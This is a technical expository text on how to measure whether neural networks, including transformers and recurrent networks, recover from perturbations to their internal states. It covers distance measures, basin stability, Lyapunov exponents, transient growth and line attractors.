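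Testing a direction chosen for its meaning requires a comparison with changes of the same size in other directions. Zhu removed the interaction between the two weight changes from the residual stream, which reduced the interaction's effect on the output by about 19 per cent. Changes of the same size in other directions had no effect or made the interaction worse, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change and not only on its size.

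### Distance, angle and output

Below, ‖x‖ is the norm, or length, of a vector x, and the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries.

| Measure | Formula | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | ‖d(k)‖ | whether later steps use the difference |
| Relative distance | ‖d(k)‖ / ‖h(k)‖ | whether the difference shrank or the state grew |
| Cosine similarity | h(k)·h′(k) / (‖h(k)‖ ‖h′(k)‖) | the same, and any difference in length |
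| Projection on the disturbed direction | d(k)·v | any part of the difference that has turned in another direction |
| Change in output (KL divergence) | Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)) | differences that do not affect the next token |

Relying on a single measure of recovery can reverse a conclusion. If a disturbance of (50, 0) turns into (0, 50), its projection on its original direction is zero, so projection alone would suggest full recovery even though the disturbance is as large as before. Jaca and colleagues note that high-dimensional activation spaces have no canonical distance, so they used several. Distances also depend on the choice of coordinates.

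The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the undisturbed model's probability for each token i, p(i), with the disturbed model's, q(i). If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.027. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Even then, the models' states may differ, and the difference may affect a later token.

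A perturbation can also change a model's output for a simpler reason than the experimenter supposes. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked the model whether it had detected an "injected thought". With a strong injection at the first layer they tested, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19. But it rose by 3.22 when they asked factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection pushed the model toward "yes" regardless of the question. Experiments that use outputs therefore need control questions like these.

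Some studies reduce recovery to a single number. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) uses the fraction of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the final layer, which was 34 to 60 per cent in Phi-3.5 but close to zero for most disturbances in Llama 3. This fraction depends only on the initial and final divergence, so it misses any growth and recovery in between. If the divergence grows from 1 to 20 and then falls to 6, the fraction is −500 per cent, even though most of the growth has reversed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) instead tracks the angle between a small component of the state and its undisturbed direction. The angle shows whether that component has turned back towards that direction, but not whether its length or the rest of the state has recovered.

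**Return time** is the first step after which the distance stays below a chosen threshold, such as a tenth of its initial size. The distance must stay below the threshold because a disturbance can shrink and then grow again. In a transformer, many disturbances will not return before the last layer, so their return time is unknown, and leaving them out would make the average too short. A disturbance at layer 25 of a 32-layer model also has fewer layers in which to fade than one at layer 5, so comparisons between starting layers should allow the same number of later layers.

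### The fraction of disturbances that return

In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) introduced basin stability, a measure for large disturbances. It is the probability that a system returns to an attractor after a random disturbance. To estimate it, an experimenter draws N disturbed states at random from a chosen region Q, runs the system from each and counts the number M that return. The estimate is M/N, which approximates the share of Q's volume in the basin of attraction if the draws are uniform.

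A simple model of the Amazon rainforest shows why measuring recovery from small disturbances is not enough. Forest cover C changes at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC while it is above a critical threshold, and below the threshold the forest dies. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at a cover of 0.8. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the forest can survive a loss of only 0.1 instead of 0.5. Small disturbances would not reveal this change, because the forest still recovers from them at the same speed, which depends on the slope of the rate equation at C = 0.8.

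The standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the true basin stability and N is the number of runs. With 500 runs it is below 0.023. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, point out that the formula does not depend on the system's dimension, so a network with thousands of units needs no more runs than one with two, though each run may take longer. If all 500 runs return, substituting the observed fraction of returns for S gives an error of zero, which is too low, because a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent would still be compatible with that result at the 95 per cent level.

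Basin stability depends on Q. For the attractor at 0.957 in the one-unit network tanh(2x), it is 0.5 if Q runs from −2 to 2, and 1 if Q runs from 0 to 2. In a 4,096-dimensional ball, 99 per cent of the volume lies in the outer 0.1 per cent or so of the radius, so uniform draws from the ball test almost only perturbations close to the maximum size. Estimating the fraction that returns at each of a range of fixed sizes is more informative.

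*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) supplements basin stability with a second measure, the size of the smallest disturbance that pushes the state out of the basin. For the one-unit network this size is 0.957, enough to move the state from the attractor down to zero. Basin stability can be high while this threshold is low, since a basin may fill most of Q and still have an edge very close to the attractor in one direction. *Recovery time after localized perturbations in complex dynamical networks* (2017) also uses single-node basin stability, which counts how often the network returns after disturbances to a single unit. For a transformer, one could disturb one token position at a time.

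Near the boundary between two basins, a rounding error can send a run to the wrong attractor, which can make it hard to tell whether the run has returned. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries. Reducing the numerical precision changed the outcome of some runs but barely changed the fraction that reached each attractor. In another system, the basins were so finely mixed that every neighbourhood of a point in one basin contained parts of the others, and the estimated fractions varied by up to 50 per cent. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision. If it changes by less than the standard error, rounding has no significant effect.

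Basin stability in the original sense is undefined for a stack of layers, because the stack ends before we can establish where a state would finally settle. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) describes a version with a fixed time limit, and *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* describes one that takes the return time into account. For a transformer, the corresponding measure is the fraction of perturbed states that come within a specified distance of the unperturbed trajectory, or of a specified set of states, by a given layer.

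### Lyapunov exponents

Lyapunov exponents describe the fate of very small disturbances over a long run. The largest exponent is the limit, as t goes to infinity, of

(1/t) ln(‖d(t)‖ / ‖d(0)‖)

for a vanishingly small initial difference in a typical direction. An exponent of −0.1 means that disturbances shrink by about 10 per cent per step on average. At a fixed point, the exponents are the logarithms of the sizes of the eigenvalues. In the one-unit network, the exponent is about −1.8 at 0.957 and 0.69 at the unstable fixed point.

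A system with n units has n exponents. Computing them is awkward because almost any small disturbance soon lines up with the fastest-growing direction, which hides the others. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, use a standard method that avoids this:

1. Run the network until it has reached its attractor, and discard this part of the run.
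2. Take n perpendicular unit vectors, and multiply them by the Jacobian at each step.
3. Before they line up, replace them with a fresh set of perpendicular unit vectors by QR decomposition. This splits the matrix of stretched vectors into perpendicular unit vectors Q and a triangular matrix R, whose diagonal entries record how far each direction has stretched.
4. Add up the logarithms of those diagonal entries over the run and divide by its length.

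The vectors also need time to settle into the right directions, so one discards the early values of R too.

The signs of the exponents help distinguish the attractors described earlier. A point attractor has only negative exponents, a line attractor has an exponent of zero along the line, and a chaotic attractor has at least one positive exponent. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network of continuous-time units to produce a sine wave. After training, the network's state moved around a cycle, and its largest exponent was zero because a disturbance along the cycle neither grows nor fades.

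Input can also change the exponents. When Engelken and colleagues drove randomly connected networks with fluctuating input, stronger input weakened the chaos, and strong enough input made the trajectories from almost all starting states merge. This merging is visible only if the paired runs receive exactly the same fluctuations. It shows that the network recovers under that input, but the network may well be chaotic without it. Testing whether the network recovers on its own requires repeating the runs with constant input or none.

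Engelken and colleagues warn that negative exponents do not guarantee recovery from a disturbance of any particular size. The one-unit network has an exponent of −1.8 at its attractor at 0.957, but a push of −1.0 still sends it to the other attractor. A study of recovery therefore needs both exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances shrink or grow, and basin stability, which measures how likely the network is to return after disturbances drawn from a chosen range.

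The negative exponents are also a demanding test of how well a network imitates another system. When they match, small disturbances fade at the same average rates in both systems. In *On the attractor in a high-dimensional neural network dynamics of reservoir computing*, Kobayashi, Nakai and colleagues (2025) found numerically that a recurrent network could reproduce all the Lyapunov exponents of its target.

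### Exponents over a fixed number of layers

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent stops after a set number of steps instead of taking the limit. For L layers with Jacobians J₁ to J_L, multiply the matrices in order to obtain J = J_L … J₂J₁. Like a single Jacobian, this product turns a tiny ball of disturbances into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the factors of stretching or shrinking along the ellipsoid's axes. If σ₁ is the largest, the largest finite-time exponent is

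λ₁(L) = (1/L) ln σ₁

Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of the Jacobian across L layers, evaluated at a given input. If σ₁ is below 1, every sufficiently small disturbance to that input is smaller after L layers. If σ₁ is above 1, small disturbances grow in at least one direction but may shrink in most others. For random directions, the average squared growth is the mean of the squared singular values. A study should report both this average and σ₁.

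*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) maps this exponent across the inputs of feedforward networks, in which each layer has its own weights. In the first task, the networks classified points in a plane as inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, high exponents formed a ridge along the circle, where a small shift across the boundary changed the output a great deal. The networks were much less sensitive to shifts in inputs well inside either class.

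Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that classified handwritten digits, with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each. The images formed ten clusters, one per digit, and the exponents near the centres were very small or negative. Classification errors were more common where the exponent was high. When they changed an image of a 9 into a 4 step by step, the exponent rose near the boundary between the two digits and fell again beyond it.

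They call the two sides of the boundary in the first task basins of attraction, but the network has only a few layers and the computation ends after the last one. Low exponents within a class show that the layers do not spread nearby inputs far apart. The ridges also faded as the layers were widened, and in theory the exponent is the same for every input at infinite width. A wide network without ridges may therefore still have sharp boundaries between classes.

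The exponent λ₁(L) is an average per layer, so the same total growth of a disturbance gives a smaller exponent in a deeper network. A tenfold stretch, for example, gives an exponent of 0.29 over 8 layers but only 0.07 over 32. In the first task, the total stretching on the ridge, Lλ₁(L), levelled off as the networks became deeper.

A full Jacobian is impractical for a large transformer. For a 100-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, it would have about 168 billion entries. One can estimate σ₁ without storing the matrix by multiplying a vector alternately by J and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. Software for training networks can do both multiplications.

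### Why eigenvalues mislead over few steps

An earlier example showed a disturbance that quadrupled before it faded. The effect can last much longer. Consider the rule a(t+1) = 0.9a(t) + 5b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.9b(t), whose matrix has the rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of 1 in b behaves as follows:

| Step | Size of the disturbance | Largest finite-time exponent |
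|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 6.1 | 0.06 |
| 55 | 0.93 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.015 | −0.04 |
| limit | 0 | −0.105 |

Units a and b each lose a tenth of their value per step, and each step also adds five times the current value of b to a. If a disturbance sets b to 1 while a is 0, then a equals 5t × 0.9^(t−1) after t steps, which peaks at about 19.4 at steps 9 and 10. An experiment that stopped after 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, would show sixfold growth, even though every disturbance in this system eventually dies out. This disturbance takes 80 steps to fall below a tenth of its initial size, whereas a disturbance to a alone takes 22.

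This happens because the matrix is non-normal, which means it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) attributes temporary growth to non-perpendicular eigenvectors. Changing the lower 0.9 to 0.89 makes the mechanism easier to see. The eigenvectors are then (1, 0) and (1, −0.002), which are almost parallel. A disturbance of 1 in b equals 500 times the first eigenvector minus 500 times the second. These two large parts nearly cancel at the start, but the second shrinks slightly faster, so they cancel less and the disturbance grows to about 18.5 before it declines.

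*Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that the largest singular value, not the eigenvalues, determines how far one application of the matrix can stretch a vector. For a non-normal matrix, this value exceeds 1 even if all the eigenvalues have size 1. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) finds the greatest amplification at any time by calculating the largest singular value for every length of run and taking the maximum. In the example above, changing the 5 to 10 doubles the peak to 38.7 and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

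*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a bound for a matrix with a full set of eigenvectors. After t steps, a disturbance is at most κρᵗ times its initial size, where ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue and κ is 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors and rises as they become more nearly parallel. With κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, the bound stays above 1 for about 700 steps. The bound can be far above the actual growth. For the matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.89, κ is also about 1,000, and at step 9 the bound is 387 while the actual growth is 18.5. Measuring the singular values directly is much more accurate.

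### When the state grows around the disturbance

Temporary growth can hide recovery, and growth of the state itself can imitate it. Suppose the norm of the undisturbed state doubles from one layer to the next, while the disturbance stays at right angles to it and keeps a length of 50:

| Norm of the state | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
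| 200 | 50 | 0.250 | 0.970 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.992 |

Judged by cosine similarity, the return is nearly complete, although the layers have not corrected any of the disturbance. The similarity would still rise, to 0.963, if the disturbance grew by half at each layer, to 75 and then 112.5.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the residual stream norm increased by an average of about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model. Over those 36 layers the norm grows almost fivefold, so a disturbance of constant length would shrink to about a fifth of its initial size relative to the norm. In some of the EleutherAI models they examined, the norm fell instead. The norm also changed differently at the beginning-of-text token, so averages over positions should exclude that position.

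This illusion makes some claims of recovery hard to assess. Hahami and colleagues compared disturbed and undisturbed residual streams in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using cosine similarity, the ratio of their norms, and projection on the injected direction. The cosine similarity moved back toward 1 and the projection decayed, so they concluded that the network actively weakens disturbances. But growth of the state can bring both the cosine similarity and the ratio of norms close to 1, and the projection also decays if the disturbance turns in another direction. The network may well have corrected the disturbance, but only the absolute distance between the two streams could show whether it did.

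The main control is to report the absolute distance at every layer. The second is a baseline that assumes the layers carry the disturbance along unchanged. For each later layer, the baseline is the cosine similarity between the undisturbed state and that same state plus the original εv. If the measured similarities match this baseline, dilution is enough to explain them.

Dilution affects what the model computes. Each attention or feed-forward layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a disturbance that makes up a smaller share of the state usually has less influence on that layer's output. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that models may use the growth of the residual stream to get rid of old information, because writing larger new vectors is easier than cancelling old ones precisely. A disturbance can therefore lose its effect on the model's output even though the state has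 not returned to where it was.

### Normalisation layers

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before the next part of the network receives it. LayerNorm, the version in GPT2-XL, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies learned scaling factors and offsets. This removes some perturbations from the next layer's input immediately, even though they remain in the residual stream. For example, if an experimenter multiplies the whole state by 1.2, the next attention layer receives practically the same input and adds the same output, but the residual stream still contains the extra 20 per cent.

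Very large perturbations cause a different problem, because they can dominate the original state and create what looks like a stable region. Suppose the state has a norm of 100 and the experimenter adds a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to it. Doubling the vector's length to 2,000 turns the combined state by less than three degrees. After rescaling by length, the two combined states are almost identical, so the later layers will respond to both in much the same way.

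One can control for these effects by rotating the state instead of adding to it, which keeps its norm the same, and by keeping the disturbance within the normal spread between prompts. Another check is to repeat the disturbed run with each normalisation layer's mean and divisor held at their undisturbed values. If the recovery disappears, it depended on rescaling, but it is still real because normalisation is part of the model. Jaca and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward parts expand disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the expansion.

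### Information from undisturbed parts of the model

If an experimenter perturbs only the last token's vector, attention in later layers can copy information again from the intact earlier positions and bring the last position close to its unperturbed state. This recovery is weak evidence about whether the model would recover from the same perturbation at every position. The simplest control is to perturb every position at once and compare.

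Another control is to stop undisturbed tokens from passing information to the disturbed position. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another, and compares its effect with that of blocking random connections. A recovery experiment must block the same connections in the disturbed and undisturbed runs, because blocking is itself a disturbance. If recovery weakens much more than it does with random blocking, the undisturbed tokens were supplying the missing information.

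The total distance should include all positions, because a disturbance can spread beyond the position where it was introduced. When Hahami and colleagues disturbed one sentence in a prompt, attention from the final position to that sentence increased, which gave the disturbance a route to the final position. An experimenter who measured only the disturbed sentence could record a recovery while the difference was spreading to other positions.

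Later layers can also restore something the experimenter removed from a single position. When Zhu erased the interaction between two weight changes, later layers rebuilt it to 99 per cent of its normal size unless the erasure was close to the output. According to Zhu, the erasure left the separate effects of the two weight changes in place, and these generated the interaction again.

An erased component can return even if the later layers don't respond to the damage. Suppose a component has size 10 at layer 5 and later layers add 90 to it in every run. If the experimenter erases the 10, the component still reaches 90, compared with 100 in the undisturbed run. It appears to be 90 per cent restored, but the difference between the runs is still 10. Comparing what the later layers add in each run shows whether they correct the damage. To reduce the difference, they would have to add more than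 90 in the disturbed run.

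## Fixed points and line attractors in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks with constant input can have attractors in the full sense. To find them in a network with hundreds of units, researchers search for fixed points and examine how small disturbances around each one behave. In networks that classify text or remember an angle, they have found lines and rings of states that are very nearly fixed.

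### Finding the fixed points

Running a network until it stops moving finds only stable fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, also wanted to find saddles, which are fixed points that attract along some directions and repel along others. Their method turns the search into a minimisation problem:

1. Freeze the trained weights and hold the input constant, often at zero.
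2. Define q(x) = ½‖F(x) − x‖², where F(x) is the state that follows x. This is half the squared distance the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at fixed points.
3. Start from many states that the network visits during its task, and adjust each one to reduce q until q stops falling.
4. Keep the results where q is close to zero and remove duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point. Eigenvalues above 1 in size belong to unstable directions.

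Sussillo and Barak use the state's velocity in place of F(x) − x because their networks run in continuous time. In such networks, a disturbance fades if its eigenvalue has a negative real part.

Reducing q can lead to a different point than running the network does. The one-unit network tanh(2x), started at 0.1, converges to the attractor at 0.957. Reducing q from the same start leads to the unstable fixed point at 0, as it does from anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.44. The endpoint of a search therefore doesn't show which basin the starting point is in. The search also misses cycles. For tanh(−2x), whose attractor alternates between 0.957 and −0.957, it finds only the unstable fixed point at 0.

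Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. As they increased the size of one pulse, the network's state passed closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to move the state to a different attractor.

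### Slow points

A search can also end at a minimum where q is small but not zero. For example, the network tanh(2x + 0.6) has lost its lower attractor, but q still has a minimum at x = −0.741. The state moves only 0.034 per step there, which is why the run described earlier took so long to leave that region. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost. They use the Jacobian at slow points as well as at fixed points, because a slight drift makes little difference over the length of a task.

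Sussillo and Barak found many slow points in a 100-unit network that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. This task requires remembering two continuous quantities. The slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and only two of them were true fixed points. At every slow point, disturbances in two directions neither grew nor faded noticeably, while those in the other 98 died out quickly. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, but they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to show how states drift along the sheet.

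### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained a standard ("vanilla") recurrent network and three gated ones (LSTM, GRU and Update Gate RNN), which can control how much of the old state they keep. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The detailed results below are for the LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews.

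From any of its usual states, the network almost stopped changing within a few steps when the input was set to zero. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. At each of them, the mean squared change per unit was below 10⁻⁸, so a typical unit changed by less than 0.0001 per step. Even if this drift never changed direction, it would total less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review of about 175 words. The curve lined up with the direction the output layer uses to classify the review.

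The eigenvalues show how long a disturbance lasts in the network. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words. For a fading disturbance, this is the number of words it takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial size. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest had shorter ones. Over 175 words, a disturbance would keep about 84 per cent of its size in the slowest direction and 17 per cent in the next two.

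#### How words move the state

Maheswaranathan and colleagues estimated a word's immediate effect on the state by multiplying the word's input vector by a second Jacobian, which describes how the next state depends on the input. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much less effect. Only part of each push lasts, and that part may point in a different direction from the full push.

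A two-unit network shows how this works. Let a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.5b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5b(t). An input that adds 1 to b raises a by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, until b has decayed to zero and a has risen by 1. An input that adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b has no lasting effect. The lasting effect is the sum of the inputs to a and b, and it appears entirely in a. The update matrix's left eigenvector (1, 1) determines how much of an input lasts, and its right eigenvector (1, 0) gives the direction in which it lasts.

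In the LSTM, positive and negative words had large components of opposite sign along the left eigenvector for the slowest direction, and neutral words had almost none. The corresponding right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points. A word such as "delicious" therefore moves the state some distance along the curve, where it stays until another such word arrives, so the network roughly counts positive and negative words.

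#### How good the linear approximation is

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next state with the prediction of the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The one-step error was about 10 per cent of the length of the state vector. This measure is lenient, because predicting no movement would also give a small error if most words moved the state only slightly. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. However, a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. The approximation explains the direction of each word's effect better than it predicts the state at the end of a review.

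If the networks mainly count words, a classifier that ignores word order should do about as well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested one, known as a bag-of-words model:

| Test accuracy (%) | Bag of words | Vanilla | Update Gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

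All three gated networks beat it only on Yelp, by about two percentage points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the difference came from phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this in a GRU trained on an artificial task, where "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The GRU again had a line of slow points with one eigenvalue very close to 1. The temporary effects of the two modifiers corresponded to other directions, in which disturbances fade.

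The line appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, but the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), earlier studies found that networks with N categories have attractors in the shape of an (N−1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four.

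### Why an exact line attractor breaks

Every point on an exact line attractor is a fixed point, so the velocity along the line is zero everywhere. A small change in the weights usually adds a small velocity that varies along the line. Fixed points then remain only where this new velocity is zero, and these are normally isolated.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other. The rate of change of x₁ is −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂), and that of x₂ is −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁). When w is exactly 1, every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is fixed. Changing w by one per cent destroys the line:

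| w | Eigenvalue along the line | Eigenvalue across it | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −1.99 | one, stable, in the middle |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | the whole segment |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | −2.01 | a stable one at each end, a saddle between |

Ring attractors are just as fragile. When Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a six-neuron model of how flies keep track of their heading, the ring of fixed points collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated ones. Since the weights of real neurons fluctuate constantly, this seems to rule out exact continuous attractors in the brain. They are also unlikely in artificial networks, because training rarely produces exactly the right weights.

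### Slow manifolds as memories

Ságodi and colleagues reply that a network doesn't need an exact continuous attractor to remember something for a limited time. At w = 0.99, a disturbance across the line shrinks to about a seventh of its size in one unit of time, while one along the line is still at 90 per cent after ten. The network therefore looks like a line attractor when observed for ten units and like a point attractor when observed for 500.

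A theorem by Fenichel shows that this is typical. Suppose a smooth system has a bounded, connected continuous attractor, and states approach it at a rate that stays above some minimum. After any sufficiently small change to the system's dynamics, a nearby set of the same shape remains, called a slow manifold. States approach it quickly, then drift slowly along it. The slow manifold is invariant, except that states may leave through any edges it has. A ring has no edges, so states on a slow ring stay on it, and the ring must contain either alternating stable fixed points and saddles or a cycle that goes all the way round.

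The top speed on the slow manifold limits how quickly the network loses a stored value. The average error, which is the distance between the state at time t and its starting position averaged over all starting points, is at most t times the top speed. At w = 0.99 the top speed is about 0.007, so the average error after ten units of time is at most 0.07, and its actual value is about 0.034. The bound is not very informative at long times, when every state ends up at the middle of the line and the stored value is lost.

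Sussillo and Barak had already seen something similar when they added random noise to the weights of their moving-average network. The sheet of slow points remained in roughly the same place. States drifted along it faster, but the output's mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average.

Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units to track a heading or remember a position on a circle. All the solutions they examined had a slow manifold of the right shape, most often a ring with alternating stable points and saddles. At the training length of 256 steps, the memory error stayed within the theoretical bound. Networks that performed equally well at this length could differ greatly over longer periods, because each state eventually drifts to an attractor. The final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points on the ring.

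The training method favoured this result because Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden states, which rewards networks that correct disturbances away from the ring, and used a linear output layer. They acknowledge that oscillating networks may be able to store the same information if the output layer is nonlinear. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) describes networks that divide each unit's activity by a measure of the whole group's activity. When these networks had to remember a position, the top speed on their slow manifold was only about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴.

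Strictly speaking, the attractors on such a ring are its stable fixed points, or a cycle if it has one. Experimenters studying recovery should therefore measure disturbances along the ring separately from those away from it, and report how long the run lasted.

### Exact fixed points and basin boundaries

A list of fixed points doesn't show where one basin ends and the next begins. This boundary is easier to calculate in piecewise-linear networks, whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU function max(0, z). The states of a network with M such units fall into up to 2^M regions, according to which units are positive, and the network's update rule is linear within each region.

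A single unit that follows z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(0, z(t)) − 1 has two fixed points. For negative z the rule is 0.5z − 1, which gives a fixed point at −2. For positive z it is 1.5z − 1, which gives a fixed point at 2. Both are valid because each lies in the region where its equation applies. The point at −2 is stable because the slope there is 0.5, and the point at 2 is unstable because the slope there is 1.5. The unit returns to −2 from any state below 2 and grows without limit from any state above 2. If the constant were +1, each solution would fall in the wrong region and there would be no fixed points.

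Checking every region is impractical in a large network, since even 30 units give about a billion regions. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) introduced SCYFI, a heuristic search that starts from randomly chosen regions. It locates fixed points and cycles exactly, but may miss some. They also proved that certain changes in a network's attractors during training make the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, explode or vanish.

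*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) then used these points to trace basin boundaries. The boundary between two basins is often the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of states that converge to the saddle. Near the saddle, the eigenvectors give this set directly. The algorithm then runs sample points from this set backward in time into neighbouring regions, fits the next piece of the boundary there, and repeats.

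The distance from an attractor to the boundary between basins of attraction is the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the network switch attractors. In a 15-unit network trained to make a two-way choice, the two attractors were about equally far from the boundary, at 0.34 and 0.32. A 25-unit network fitted to recordings from a cortical neuron had a stable resting state and a cycle of 38 states that corresponded to repeated firing. The resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the cycle was 2.3 from it at its closest point, so a smaller disturbance could push the network out of the resting state than out of the cycle.

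The method works only if the network can be run backward, so Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues added a penalty during training to encourage this. It also requires finding the relevant saddles first, and it cannot represent the fractal boundaries that chaos can produce. The reconstructed boundary had a quality score of 0.95 out of 1 for the choice network but only 0.76 for the neuron model.

*Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) approximates the boundary between basins of attraction in smooth networks by training a second network to compute a function of the state that grows exponentially along every trajectory. A state on the boundary never reaches an attractor, and the function must be zero there to avoid growing forever. For the system in which x changes at the rate x − x³, one such function is x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero at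 the boundary x = 0. In a 64-unit network that stored one bit, the zeros of the learned function closely matched boundary crossings found by simulation. They also showed that a disturbance could switch the memory while being smaller than the push needed straight toward the other attractor.

### Networks driven by changing input

All these methods hold the input constant, but most recurrent networks receive input that keeps changing. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, object that many networks never settle at a fixed point, or perform important computations before they settle. Even if a network settles, its fixed points do not determine the shape of the set of states it passes through.

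Sussillo and Barak partly answer the first objection. They trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a different constant input. Each oscillation stayed far from the fixed point it circled, but the eigenvalues at that point still predicted its frequency. This approach needs an input that stays constant long enough to define the fixed point.

Pellegrino and Chadwick measure how sensitive the state is to the input at each moment. They prove that if m quantities specify the whole input over time, the states lie on a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra one. For each input quantity θ, they compute the vector a = ∂x/∂θ, which describes how the state at a given time would differ if θ had been slightly different. This vector starts at zero and changes at the rate Ja + B(du/dθ), where J is the Jacobian at the current state, B contains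 the input weights and u is the input. The dot products of these vectors form a Riemannian metric, a table of numbers that gives distances on the surface. The diagonal entry for θ is the squared length of a.

For example, suppose one input sets a unit that keeps its value, and another sets a unit whose value halves at each step. After five steps, the entry for the first input is still 1, but the entry for the second has fallen to about 0.001, so the network has effectively discarded the second input.

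Pellegrino and Chadwick found this kind of compression in two tasks:

- **Choosing which input to use.** A network received two noisy inputs and a cue that told it which one mattered, and had to output the sign of that input. At first the state was about equally sensitive to both. By the time of the answer, its sensitivity to the irrelevant input had fallen considerably, and its sensitivity to the relevant one was greatest near the boundary between the two answers.
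- **Remembering two angles.** A network saw two angles in turn and had to reproduce them in order after a delay. Its states formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one direction for each angle. The torus kept its shape during the delay, then shrank along whichever angle the network was not currently reproducing.

Finding the fixed points alone would not show when this compression occurs. But in the first task, the network also approached a set of stable fixed points by the time it answered, so the two kinds of analysis complement each other. Pellegrino and Chadwick note that networks with different connections can have the same metric, and that they studied noise only with one fixed random sequence.

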